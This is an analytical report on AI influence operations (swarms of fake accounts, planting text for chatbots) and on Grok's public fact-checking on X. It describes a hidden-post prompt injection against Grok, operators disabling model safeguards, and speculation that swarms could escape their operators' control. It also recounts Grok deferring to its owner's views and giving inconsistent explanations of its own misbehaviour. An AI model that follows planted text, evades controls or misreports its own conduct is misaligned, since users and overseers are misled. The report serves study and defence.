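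*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this more directly with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. However, Kalla's participants were using a chatbot that concealed its attempt to persuade them, while the Zurich accounts on Reddit argued openly and concealed that they were AI.

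Opinions also drift back. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their 2026 experiments after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and that the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A delta does not reflect this drift, because it stays on the page whatever the poster later thinks.

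Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuasion in experiments has not carried over into the real world. But influence that fades can still matter on the day of a vote, and a small effect can add up if people encounter it often. AI makes that repetition easy. A human member would need months of free time to post 1,783 careful comments, whereas the Zurich researchers only had to check what their models had written.

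## Coordinated groups of AI accounts

The Zurich researchers tested whether one comment could change one person's mind. A group of AI accounts could also influence people by making an opinion look popular. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that a single operator could run thousands of AI accounts that pass for unconnected people. *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026), an announcement from BI Norwegian Business School, where co-author Jonas Kunst works, likens such a group to a social organism.

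Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared aim while wording their messages differently. The agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to spot because they mostly repeated fixed messages on a schedule. In the forum thread about the hospital, a swarm might appear as a retired porter, a young mother and a student who have chatted there for months and who each come to favour the closure in their own way.

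The operator sets the goal, but real people can become part of the collective. A member who finds the porter convincing and repeats his argument to her neighbours is spreading the operator's message, although she has never heard of the operator.

### Why independence matters

When people guess the number of beans in a jar, their errors cancel well only if they guess independently. If a typical guess is off by 200 beans, the average of 100 independent guesses is typically off by 200/√100, or 20 beans.

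Suppose an operator adds 50 accounts that all give the same guess, which is no better or worse than anyone else's. Their errors can't cancel, because they are one error counted 50 times. The number of independent guesses that would be equally reliable is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squares of each guesser's votes:

150² / (100 × 1² + 50²) ≈ 8.7

The average of all 150 guesses is therefore about as reliable as the average of nine people's guesses, and its typical error rises from 20 beans to 68. An operator who wanted to mislead the crowd could make the error larger by choosing a guess far too high.

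The same thing can happen to opinions. Suppose 100 people discuss a proposal that 40 support and 60 oppose, and one operator adds 50 accounts in support.

| | Support | Oppose | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| What readers see | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Independent voices, with the operator counted once | 41 | 60 | 41% |

Suppose 100 people are discussing a proposal that 40 support and 60 oppose, and one operator adds 50 AI accounts that support it. Readers see 150 voices, although there are only 101 including the operator. Support appears to rise from 40% to 60%, exactly reversing the split, and 21 accounts would have been enough to put the minority ahead. Schroeder and colleagues say that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence. If 15 of the 60 opponents change their minds because they believe they are outnumbered,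 55 people now support the proposal and 45 oppose it. This majority will remain even if the platform then deletes all 50 accounts.

The example exaggerates how independent people are to begin with, since friends copy one another and read the same news. But those influences push people in many directions, while the operator chooses a single direction to push them in.

### Networks that investigators have found

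In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media described an early case in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. The network, fox8, had 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious websites. Some accounts could be identified because they posted the chatbot's refusals, including its stock phrase about being an AI language model. Programs that try to recognise AI-written text could not tell the accounts from people, but the accounts stood out because they regularly replied to and reposted one another. A more careful operator would have removed the refusals, so similar networks may have gone unnoticed.

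Governments run such networks too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) reports that American investigators searched 968 accounts in a Russian "bot farm" that used AI and seized two of its domain names.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that every covert influence network it describes used generative AI in some form, if only for profile pictures. One network based in Israel had 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts and probably worked for several clients. Its automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments on its main accounts' posts to make those posts look popular. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of its Instagram accounts, though some of these followers may also have been fake.

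It is less certain that AI agents now run whole campaigns. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* carries a *New York Times* report from September 2026, in which unnamed American officials and security researchers say they do. They say groups in Iran, China and Israel released hundreds of agents that opened fake accounts on their own and filled them with posts. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and had nearly 80,000 followers.

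Meta describes what appears to be the same Iranian operation in more modest terms. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed 35 accounts with about 79,400 followers, and that the operators had used AI for some of the content, including memes. The operators also tried unsuccessfully to get politicians and news outlets to work with them. If Meta's description is complete, people may have done much of what the officials attribute to AI agents.

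The Israeli firm IntelEye is stronger evidence because it admits giving accounts to agents. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* reports that the firm bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and had agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek run them. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. A co-founder says that this was defensive research and that the agents did little to boost engagement. Posting on both sides is consistent with an experiment, but also with an attempt to inflame an argument.

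Agents do not seem to have become standard in the largest state operations. The contractor Two Six Technologies found that Russian and Chinese accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. Its report *More Sophistication, Less Slop* concludes that operators are probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more, and are not widely using agents to create accounts.

### What is still a forecast

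None of these cases clearly has every feature of a swarm.

| Feature | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lasting identities | Meta found invented people with matching photographs, videos and biographies |
| A shared aim in varied words | Meta found AI comments adapted to each post |
| Work on several platforms | Meta found this in several networks, and officials report it for agents |
| Little human supervision | IntelEye admits it on a small scale, and unnamed officials report it elsewhere |
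| Adaptation to people's reactions as they arrive | No network is publicly known to do this at scale |

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026). In October 2026 they saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply local knowledge, credibility and judgement while AI supplies translation, volume and variety. Their analysis of Mali and Ethiopia also shows how a swarm could influence people who never go online. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the Internet in 2025, but Internet users there include journalists, teachers and religious leaders. If a swarm made a view falsely appear to have majority support online, a radio talk show could spread that impression to people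 who are offline, and listeners would have no way to see which accounts it came from.

Simulations suggest what a better-organised network could do. Menczer's group modelled how posts spread through a real network of followers, then added fake accounts. Low-quality posts were most likely to go viral when many real users followed the fake accounts. Targeting influential users did less harm. These results depend on the model's assumptions about what people share, and real users may grow suspicious or leave.

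Schroeder and colleagues' most speculative idea is that a swarm might escape its operator's control. If thousands of agents divide up their work and develop their own norms, those norms could change suddenly and override the limits set by the agents' designers. The operator would then face a version of Schneider's megasystem control problem. There is no evidence that this has happened to an influence campaign.

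### Whether fake crowds change opinions

Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign is the best-known reason to doubt that coordinated accounts influence people. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study that found 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the campaign's posts and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that the campaign also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust, and that it relied on human staff, who are more expensive than AI, post more slowly and can try fewer versions of a message.

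That reply explains how operators could write more, but not how they would get more readers. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the monitoring company Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six races. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reports that roughly one post in nine showed signs of coming from fake or coordinated accounts, yet real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. Cyabra found no evidence that the accounts changed any votes. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes three groups of China-linked accounts that got most of their attention from one another.

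Operators also have reasons to exaggerate. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that internal documents from two campaigns apparently used misleading calculations to overstate their success, and that the Iranian campaign's batches of comments attracted little engagement. In another campaign, bots also seem to have provided the views. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* cites a video with 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts.

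However, a small audience can include the people an operator most wants to reach. In the Georgia governor's races that Cyabra studied, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to two candidates' posts. A candidate who reads those replies to learn what voters think gets a distorted picture, even if few voters see the replies. Schroeder and colleagues also fear coordinated harassment, in which the victim is the main audience. A journalist who receives 500 abusive messages may stop writing about a subject, even if no one else reads them.

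The experiments on how persuasive a single AI can be don't settle the matter either, because they measured the effect of an argument, not of an apparent majority. A direct test would have to deceive a real community, which would raise the same objections as the Zurich experiment.

Some researchers think the greater harm is a gradual loss of trust. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented, and that election results can't measure this effect. Schroeder and colleagues add that operators may welcome exposure, since people who learn of one fake crowd may start to suspect real ones. This argument is plausible, but it makes the warning harder to test, because a campaign that changes no votes can still count as a success.

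### Text planted for other AI systems

A swarm's posts may also influence people who never see them, through AI systems that use text from the web. Schroeder and colleagues call doing this deliberately "LLM grooming", and give the example of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which publishes the same articles on hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant mainly for programs that collect text for language models.

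Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers through its training data or, much faster, through a web search. On 20 October 2026 a Russia-linked group posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that by the next morning Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim. Developers don't retrain their models overnight, so the chatbots presumably found it through live searches. It is unclear whether the group meant to fool the chatbots. The claim was so new that reliable sources had not yet rebutted it. In such a gap, known as a data void, a search finds little that contradicts a false story.

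A person who checked the accusation with all three systems would have received three matching answers from one source. The 50 accounts posed the same problem, but here none of the companies that ran the chatbots wanted to deceive anyone.

False claims that enter training data could last longer, because correcting them on the web doesn't change a model that has already learned from the old text. Schroeder and colleagues offer evidence that operators are trying to plant such text, but not that they have changed what a leading model says. Meta filters material from known influence operations out of its training data, but this can't remove text from undiscovered operations. A filter that blocks only suspicious websites would also miss some text from known operations. One Russian network, for example, invented a think tank and placed its fabricated papers on genuine academic sites under the names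 of nonexistent authors.

The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that chatbots used for search tell users when information is scarce or poorly sourced. This warning would have suited the Talarico case, but it helps less when an operator has had months to fill the gap with its own material.

### Detecting coordination

Investigators look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. Suppose two accounts each post in 10 of the roughly 1,000 ten-minute periods in a week. If they are unrelated, they should post in the same period about 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.1 times a week, so eight matches would be suspicious. But both account holders may have been watching the same televised debate, so investigators also need other signs, such as shared technical details or identical links.

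This approach has the advantage that nobody has to judge whether a post is true. Meta says the approach still works against networks that use AI, and that it found all the networks in its report through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. That is encouraging, but the report can only describe networks that Meta found. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary their timing and wording until they resemble a real grassroots campaign. If platforms then make their detectors more sensitive, they will also remove more genuine campaigners.

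Removing accounts seldom stops a campaign for good. X suspended 80% of the accounts that Bloomberg had linked to the campaign with the inflated views, but new ones appeared. Frequent removals do raise an operator's costs, however. IntelEye had to buy about ten accounts for each one that worked, although it is not clear why the others failed.

A company that runs an AI model can also cut off an operator. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two campaigns that the company disrupted in 2026, and OpenAI's information led Meta to the network with the invented think tank. Neither company could stop someone from using an open model on their own computers. According to the officials in the *New York Times* report, most of the operators behind the agent campaigns had switched off their models' safeguards.

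Fake accounts inflate the activity figures that help platforms sell advertising, so Schroeder and colleagues expect companies to keep the problem tolerable rather than eliminate it. The researchers want outside audits of the detectors and of the amount of bot traffic, with penalties such as removal from app stores. They also warn that a government could use these powers against platforms it dislikes.

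### Letting outsiders check

Most figures on fake accounts come from platforms or from companies that sell monitoring, and they are hard to reconcile. Two Six Technologies counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active Chinese accounts on X, whereas TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X claimed to have found 200,000 in August 2026. The two companies may have counted different things, but outsiders can't tell without X's data.

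Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to give independent researchers access that protects users' privacy, and to disclose promptly when they flag an account as part of a coordinated network. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", in which universities, civil society groups and international bodies would pool evidence. Researchers with this access could check whether agents or people ran the Iranian accounts. They would still miss campaigns in private messaging apps, and access alone would not let them remove anything.

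### Proving that an account belongs to a person

If a platform could limit each person to one account, the operator in the worked example would have one account instead of 50. The platform might be able to do this without learning anyone's name. A trusted organisation would check that someone is a real person who has not registered before, then issue a digital credential that does not reveal their identity to the platform. This could also help Heylighen's network, whose servers could not distinguish 10,000 anonymous readers from one program.

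Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but not a complete solution. Millions of people online have no official identification, and biometric checks such as iris scans create privacy risks. Attackers can hijack verified accounts, so platforms would have to repeat the checks. Dissidents and whistleblowers also need to know that no government can link their credentials to their names.

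Proof of personhood also doesn't show who writes the posts. An operator could pay 50 people to lend their credentials and have AI write everything. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest a small subscription fee, but at $1 a month, 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 a month, which would deter a hobbyist but not a state. A platform can instead give less weight to how many accounts agree, as Community Notes does by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree.

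### What disclosure laws require

By December 2026 both the European Union and California had laws that require some AI accounts to identify themselves.

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
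| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that machines can identify it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployers, who decide to use a system and how | Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot to deceive people in California in order to sell something or influence a vote | Disclose clearly that it is a bot | 1 July 2019 |

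Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains the European dates. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* notes that the draft guidelines on Article 50(1) named social media bots as an example. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reports that the final version lists AI agents. An AI account that argues with people in replies therefore seems to be covered. But the duty to disclose falls on the system's provider, and an operator who builds agents from an open model may also be the provider. The operator would then be responsible for disclosing their own deception.

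Article 50(4) has a different gap because it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A mixed operation might therefore argue that its staff are editors. Platforms mostly escape both duties. Conventus Law reports that the draft guidelines did not count platforms that only distribute AI content as deployers. The drafts also limited the exception for personal use, so it doesn't cover someone who shares a deepfake of a mayor to criticise local policy.

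California's narrower law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, applies only if the user intends to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity and to deceive them about the content, to promote a sale or influence a vote in an election. It would not cover fifty accounts demanding a hospital's closure if no election was at stake. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) adds that the law exempts platforms and covers only accounts that run with almost no human involvement, so an operator who edits many of the posts may not be covered. Victims can't sue under the law itself, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*. A bill to extend the law, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

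Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) observes that the people responsible for impersonation and fraud are the least likely to label their content. The threat of a fine won't make a foreign intelligence service label its content, because it never expects to pay. Machine-readable marks help a little because a model's provider adds them regardless of the user's intent, but someone who controls an open model may be able to remove them.

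Labels can mislead even when honest people use them. European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* describes experiments in which labelling some content made unlabelled content seem more truthful. If law-abiding companies label their AI accounts and the swarm's operators don't, readers may trust the swarm more than before.

Both laws also concern whether an account is artificial, but the damage in the worked example came from the accounts being under common control. Readers could still mistake 50 accounts marked "AI" for the assistants of 50 different people. If one person wrote the posts for 50 accounts without AI, the accounts would distort the discussion just as much but need no label.

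## Grok on X: an AI that answers in public under one owner's control

Grok posts openly as an AI, and its owner is publicly known. Elon Musk controls both its developer, xAI, and X, the platform where it replies to users in public. Grok can enter many conversations from a single account because users call it into their arguments, whereas the operator of a swarm needs many disguised accounts to do the same.

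### How an answer enters a thread

Grok began replying in X threads in March 2025. A user who doubts a post tags @grok underneath it and asks something like "is this true?" The news site Indicator reports that this was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X. Grok reads the thread, can search other posts and the web, and replies under the question, often in fewer than 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found a median wait of 59 seconds in early 2026.

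In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025. Over the next three months, Grok answered about 62% of requests. In a sample of 41,735 interactions, 51% sought information, 21.7% asked for a fact-check and 18.9% asked for support in an argument. Some interactions fell into more than one category.

Unlike a private chatbot's answers, Grok's replies on X can be read by the author of the disputed post and quoted by bystanders against either side. Mei and colleagues saw users treat Grok as a judge of disputes, and argue with it when its answer went against them. Correcting others through Grok may also spare people some abuse. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) compared 100 corrections, half made by users themselves and half through Grok. Within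 a day, 72% of the users' own corrections had drawn a personal attack, compared with none of those made through Grok. But people chose which method to use, so the two groups of disputes may have differed in other ways.

Few people see a typical Grok reply. Half the replies in Mei and colleagues' sample had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. Even so, at an average of 147 views each and about 13,000 replies an hour, a day's replies would collect roughly 46 million views.

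### Round the loop

Suppose someone on X asks Grok whether the local hospital will close. Grok finds one resident's angry post and replies that closure looks likely. A campaigner shares a screenshot with the words "Grok confirms it", and dozens of people repeat the claim. When another user asks the next day, Grok's search also returns their posts, so the evidence looks stronger even though it all comes from one resident.

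xAI has described a real loop of this kind, in a statement quoted by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison. In July 2025 some users asked Grok for its surname. It had none, so it searched the Internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Its own earlier posts had supplied the answer. xAI then told it not to trust outside sources about its identity, but that instruction does nothing for questions about hospitals.

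Grok's answers also become sources for Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia cites hundreds of posts by the @grok account and about a thousand links to conversations with Grok. In one conversation, a user asked for "dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from Grok's answer appears near the beginning of his Grokipedia article.

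A post can also act as an instruction to Grok. In February 2025, a user published hidden text on X containing a nonsense word and a request for a haiku. Willison describes how anyone who then gave Grok that word received a haiku praising the company named in the text. Planting text for AI systems this way is quicker than getting it into training data, because it takes only one post.

### May 2025: an instruction nobody had approved

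On 14 May 2025 a baseball podcast asked Grok about a player's statistics. Grok answered, then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa. It also added claims about "white genocide" to other unrelated conversations for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI later said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question, at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

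xAI reversed the change and said that whoever made it had got round the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor the system around the clock. It did not say who was responsible. Musk had publicly accused South Africa of a "genocide of white farmers", according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025). This made people suspicious, but it does not show that he ordered the change.

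Grok's explanations were inconsistent. The first, reported in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025), was that xAI had instructed it. This fits xAI's account, and Grok could have drawn it from its prompt. By the next day, Grok's answer to Mediaite was that additional training had given the subject too much weight. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* also found that the offending posts had disappeared. A model can repeat its instructions, but it has no reliable access to how it was trained, so outsiders can't depend on it to report what its owner has done.

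### July 2025: instructions that amplified the thread

The next failure began at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, when a software update restored old instructions. By the following morning Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, though people could still use Grok privately. xAI apologised that Saturday, said it had removed the old code and published a new system prompt.

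To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault goes away. It blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, these instructions led Grok to reply in the same manner.

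Willison noticed that the passage about political correctness was not in the prompts xAI had published since May. He had first suspected a published line that invited politically incorrect claims if the evidence supported them. He also relayed programmer Ian Bicking's point that small changes to a prompt don't push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, Grok's training had left it unusually easy to push in that direction, and better instructions would only partly solve the problem.

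### When Grok looked up its owner

That same week xAI released a new model, Grok 4. When users asked it about controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Willison watched it respond to a question about the Middle East by looking for anything Musk had written about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

According to xAI, Grok looked for what Musk or the company had said because it reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions, but that xAI had made it and so it should match the company's view. An owner's views can therefore influence a system without an order from the owner. xAI added an instruction for Grok to reach conclusions by independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

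The incidents combined three influences in different ways.

| Incident | System instructions | Posts that Grok read | Users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, "white genocide" | Demanded a particular response | No known role | Questions on unrelated subjects set it off |
| July, antisemitic posts | Told it to match the thread and risk offence | Supplied hate speech to match | Some requests invited offensive replies |
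| July, "MechaHitler" surname | Had not ruled out searching | Supplied the name | Asked for a surname |
| July, Musk's opinions | Had not ruled out consulting him | Supplied his views | Asked for an opinion |

xAI could fix each problem by editing instructions, even when posts or prompts had helped cause it. Users could avoid provoking Grok, but they couldn't change how it treated the next person.

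### How well it checks facts

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied about 1.67 million English-language requests on X for Grok or a rival bot, Perplexity, to check facts between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study, with 188 posts, in which the two rates were nearly equal, at 57.9% and 59.3%.

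Professionals often disagree about whether a claim is false or merely misleading, so these figures do not mean that Grok is wrong almost half the time. In the larger sample, Grok agreed with a professional about as often as another professional would. The early version found that Grok did better when researchers accessed it directly, as developers do. The public bot's accuracy therefore seems to depend partly on the model version and settings that its owner chooses for X.

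Grok has more trouble with fast-moving news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reviewed about 130,000 posts from June 2025 and found inaccurate and contradictory answers. Some were about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that had more than 6.8 million views. Reliable information is often scarce in the first hours of a war.

If several people get the same answer from Grok, it still counts as one opinion. A second bot can help expose mistakes, although two bots that search the same web can make the same mistake. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked in 2025, and flatly contradicted each other on 13.6%. When Wack and Warren gave Perplexity 600 of Grok's cases from early 2026, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding claims that Perplexity couldn't resolve.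 The newer figures cover only clear verdicts, so they are not good evidence that the bots have improved.

Wack and Warren's final sample had 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Professional fact-checkers, who choose what to check, give that verdict to about 8% of claims. Grok thus reassures people who doubt an accurate post, which fact-checkers rarely do. But 59.8% of its answers mentioned unspecified reports or searches, and only 30.4% named or linked to a source, so readers who wanted to verify most of the verdicts would have had to find sources themselves.

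### Whether people believe it

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which model had written the answer, their responses to Grok split along party lines, but their responses to Perplexity did not. On X itself, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity.

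This distrust protects people less than it might seem to. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot from the same OpenAI model. They limited each chatbot's searches to news outlets on its own side and instructed it to reflect that side's principles. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted political headlines, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again.

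The chatbots changed people's trust in both true and false headlines, even when participants saw the bot as politically opposed to them. The bot's politics mattered only for true headlines far from a participant's own views, where an opposed bot raised trust less. Participants also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong. He and colleagues paid people to have these conversations, so the effects may be smaller on X. But they set the slant by changing the chatbots' sources and instructions, which an owner could also do.

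### Who owns it and who can intervene

Musk announced in March 2025 that xAI had bought X. By November 2026 both belonged to SpaceX, his rocket company. Musk can therefore influence the model, its instructions, the posts it searches and the rules of the platform. He also decides who may use Grok. X opened the public bot to all users in August 2025, but by October 2026 it was limiting the bot's replies to paying subscribers when demand was high.

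A scandal over sexualised images tested this control more severely than the incidents of 2025. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users began tagging Grok under photographs of women and children and telling it to undress them, and the results appeared in public. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

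X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, when it limited access to paying users. It blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothes only later. xAI could presumably have stopped the images sooner, since in July it had switched off the whole public bot after 16 hours. How long harm lasts therefore depends on when the owner decides to act, as well as on how fast the owner can act.

Governments moved more slowly. In September 2025, the European Commission asked X about the antisemitic posts of July, according to SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. On 26 January 2026, it opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed Grok's risks before deploying it, as required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The case also covers X's plan to have Grok-based software recommend posts. The plan matters more than Grok's replies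 because people see recommendations without asking for them. It would bring X closer to what Schneider calls a leashed-in global brain.

Britain and California opened investigations in the same month, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok (VietNamNet, *Châu Âu điều tra diện rộng mạng xã hội của Elon Musk*). In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). New Mexico then sued Musk himself along with his companies, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*). An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December. That week, Vergnolle still regarded the Commission's case as a test of whether Europe could enforce its existing rules.

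### What could restrain the owner

xAI can redirect or stop Grok far more easily than Ayrey could stop trading in GOAT. The same access lets it slant the system quickly, since one change to the prompt affects every user at once. The change in May was conspicuous because it produced lectures about South Africa under questions about baseball. An instruction that tipped only close calls on a single subject would produce nothing so absurd. Users would also have little to compare, since 76.8% of those studied by Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, had called on Grok only once.

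Users have already caught one such change by reading Grok's published instructions. In February 2025 they found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI removed the line at once and blamed an employee, and that its chief engineer said Musk had not been involved. This check failed in July because the prompt in use contained lines that xAI had not published. Willison recommends that the public copy update automatically whenever the real one changes. Even an up-to-date copy would not show what the model learned in training or how its search ranks posts.

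Outside auditors can test Grok's answers without knowing its instructions. Suppose an auditor gives Grok 1,000 new claims about a political party each month, and it normally judges half of them true. Chance would rarely change that share by more than 4 or 5 percentage points between two months, so a drop of 10 points would need another explanation. With only 50 claims, chance could produce a 20-point change. An audit therefore needs many claims and repeated access, and the auditor also has to show that the claims have not become less accurate.

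Grok is easier to audit than a private chatbot because it answers in public. *@GrokSet* (2026), for example, gathered 182,707 of its conversations. But X can limit access to posts, and xAI deleted posts after both incidents. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for giving researchers inadequate access to data. It also ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until the end of 2026, according to Newsbeast's *Επίσημη έρευνα κατά του ΑΙ chatbot του Έλον Μασκ, Grok*. Those records could show who ordered a change to Grok, which researchers can't learn by testing its answers.

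Competition gives users a second opinion and some way to punish a biased checker. But it works best if people compare answers, and the party split suggests that many pick the bot they expect to agree with. Grok's owner could then gain loyal users by slanting it. Musk could also remove Perplexity's bot, because it answers on a platform he owns. His companies also supply some of their rivals. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, though either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

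## Community Notes: AI writes, people decide

Grok answers people on X without anyone's approval, but in Community Notes, another feature of X, people decide which AI-written notes readers see. Volunteers propose short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI systems have also written notes since September 2025, but only people may rate them.

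Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted versions of it, and Meta dropped its professional fact-checkers in the United States when it did. Notes seem to work once they appear. One study found that reposts fell by 46% after a post received a note.

### How the votes count

If a simple majority decided, the larger political side could publish whatever it liked. X instead uses a model that separates a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core as

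predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". μ is the overall average, iᵤ is the rater's leniency and iₙ is the note's general helpfulness. The f terms are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way, so the model predicts that people will rate notes from their own side higher, and those higher ratings do little to raise iₙ.

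Raters don't have to declare their politics. The algorithm looks for the values that best fit everyone's ratings, and people who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoint values. In practice, the scale runs roughly from left to right. The basic rule is to publish a note if iₙ is above 0.40 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

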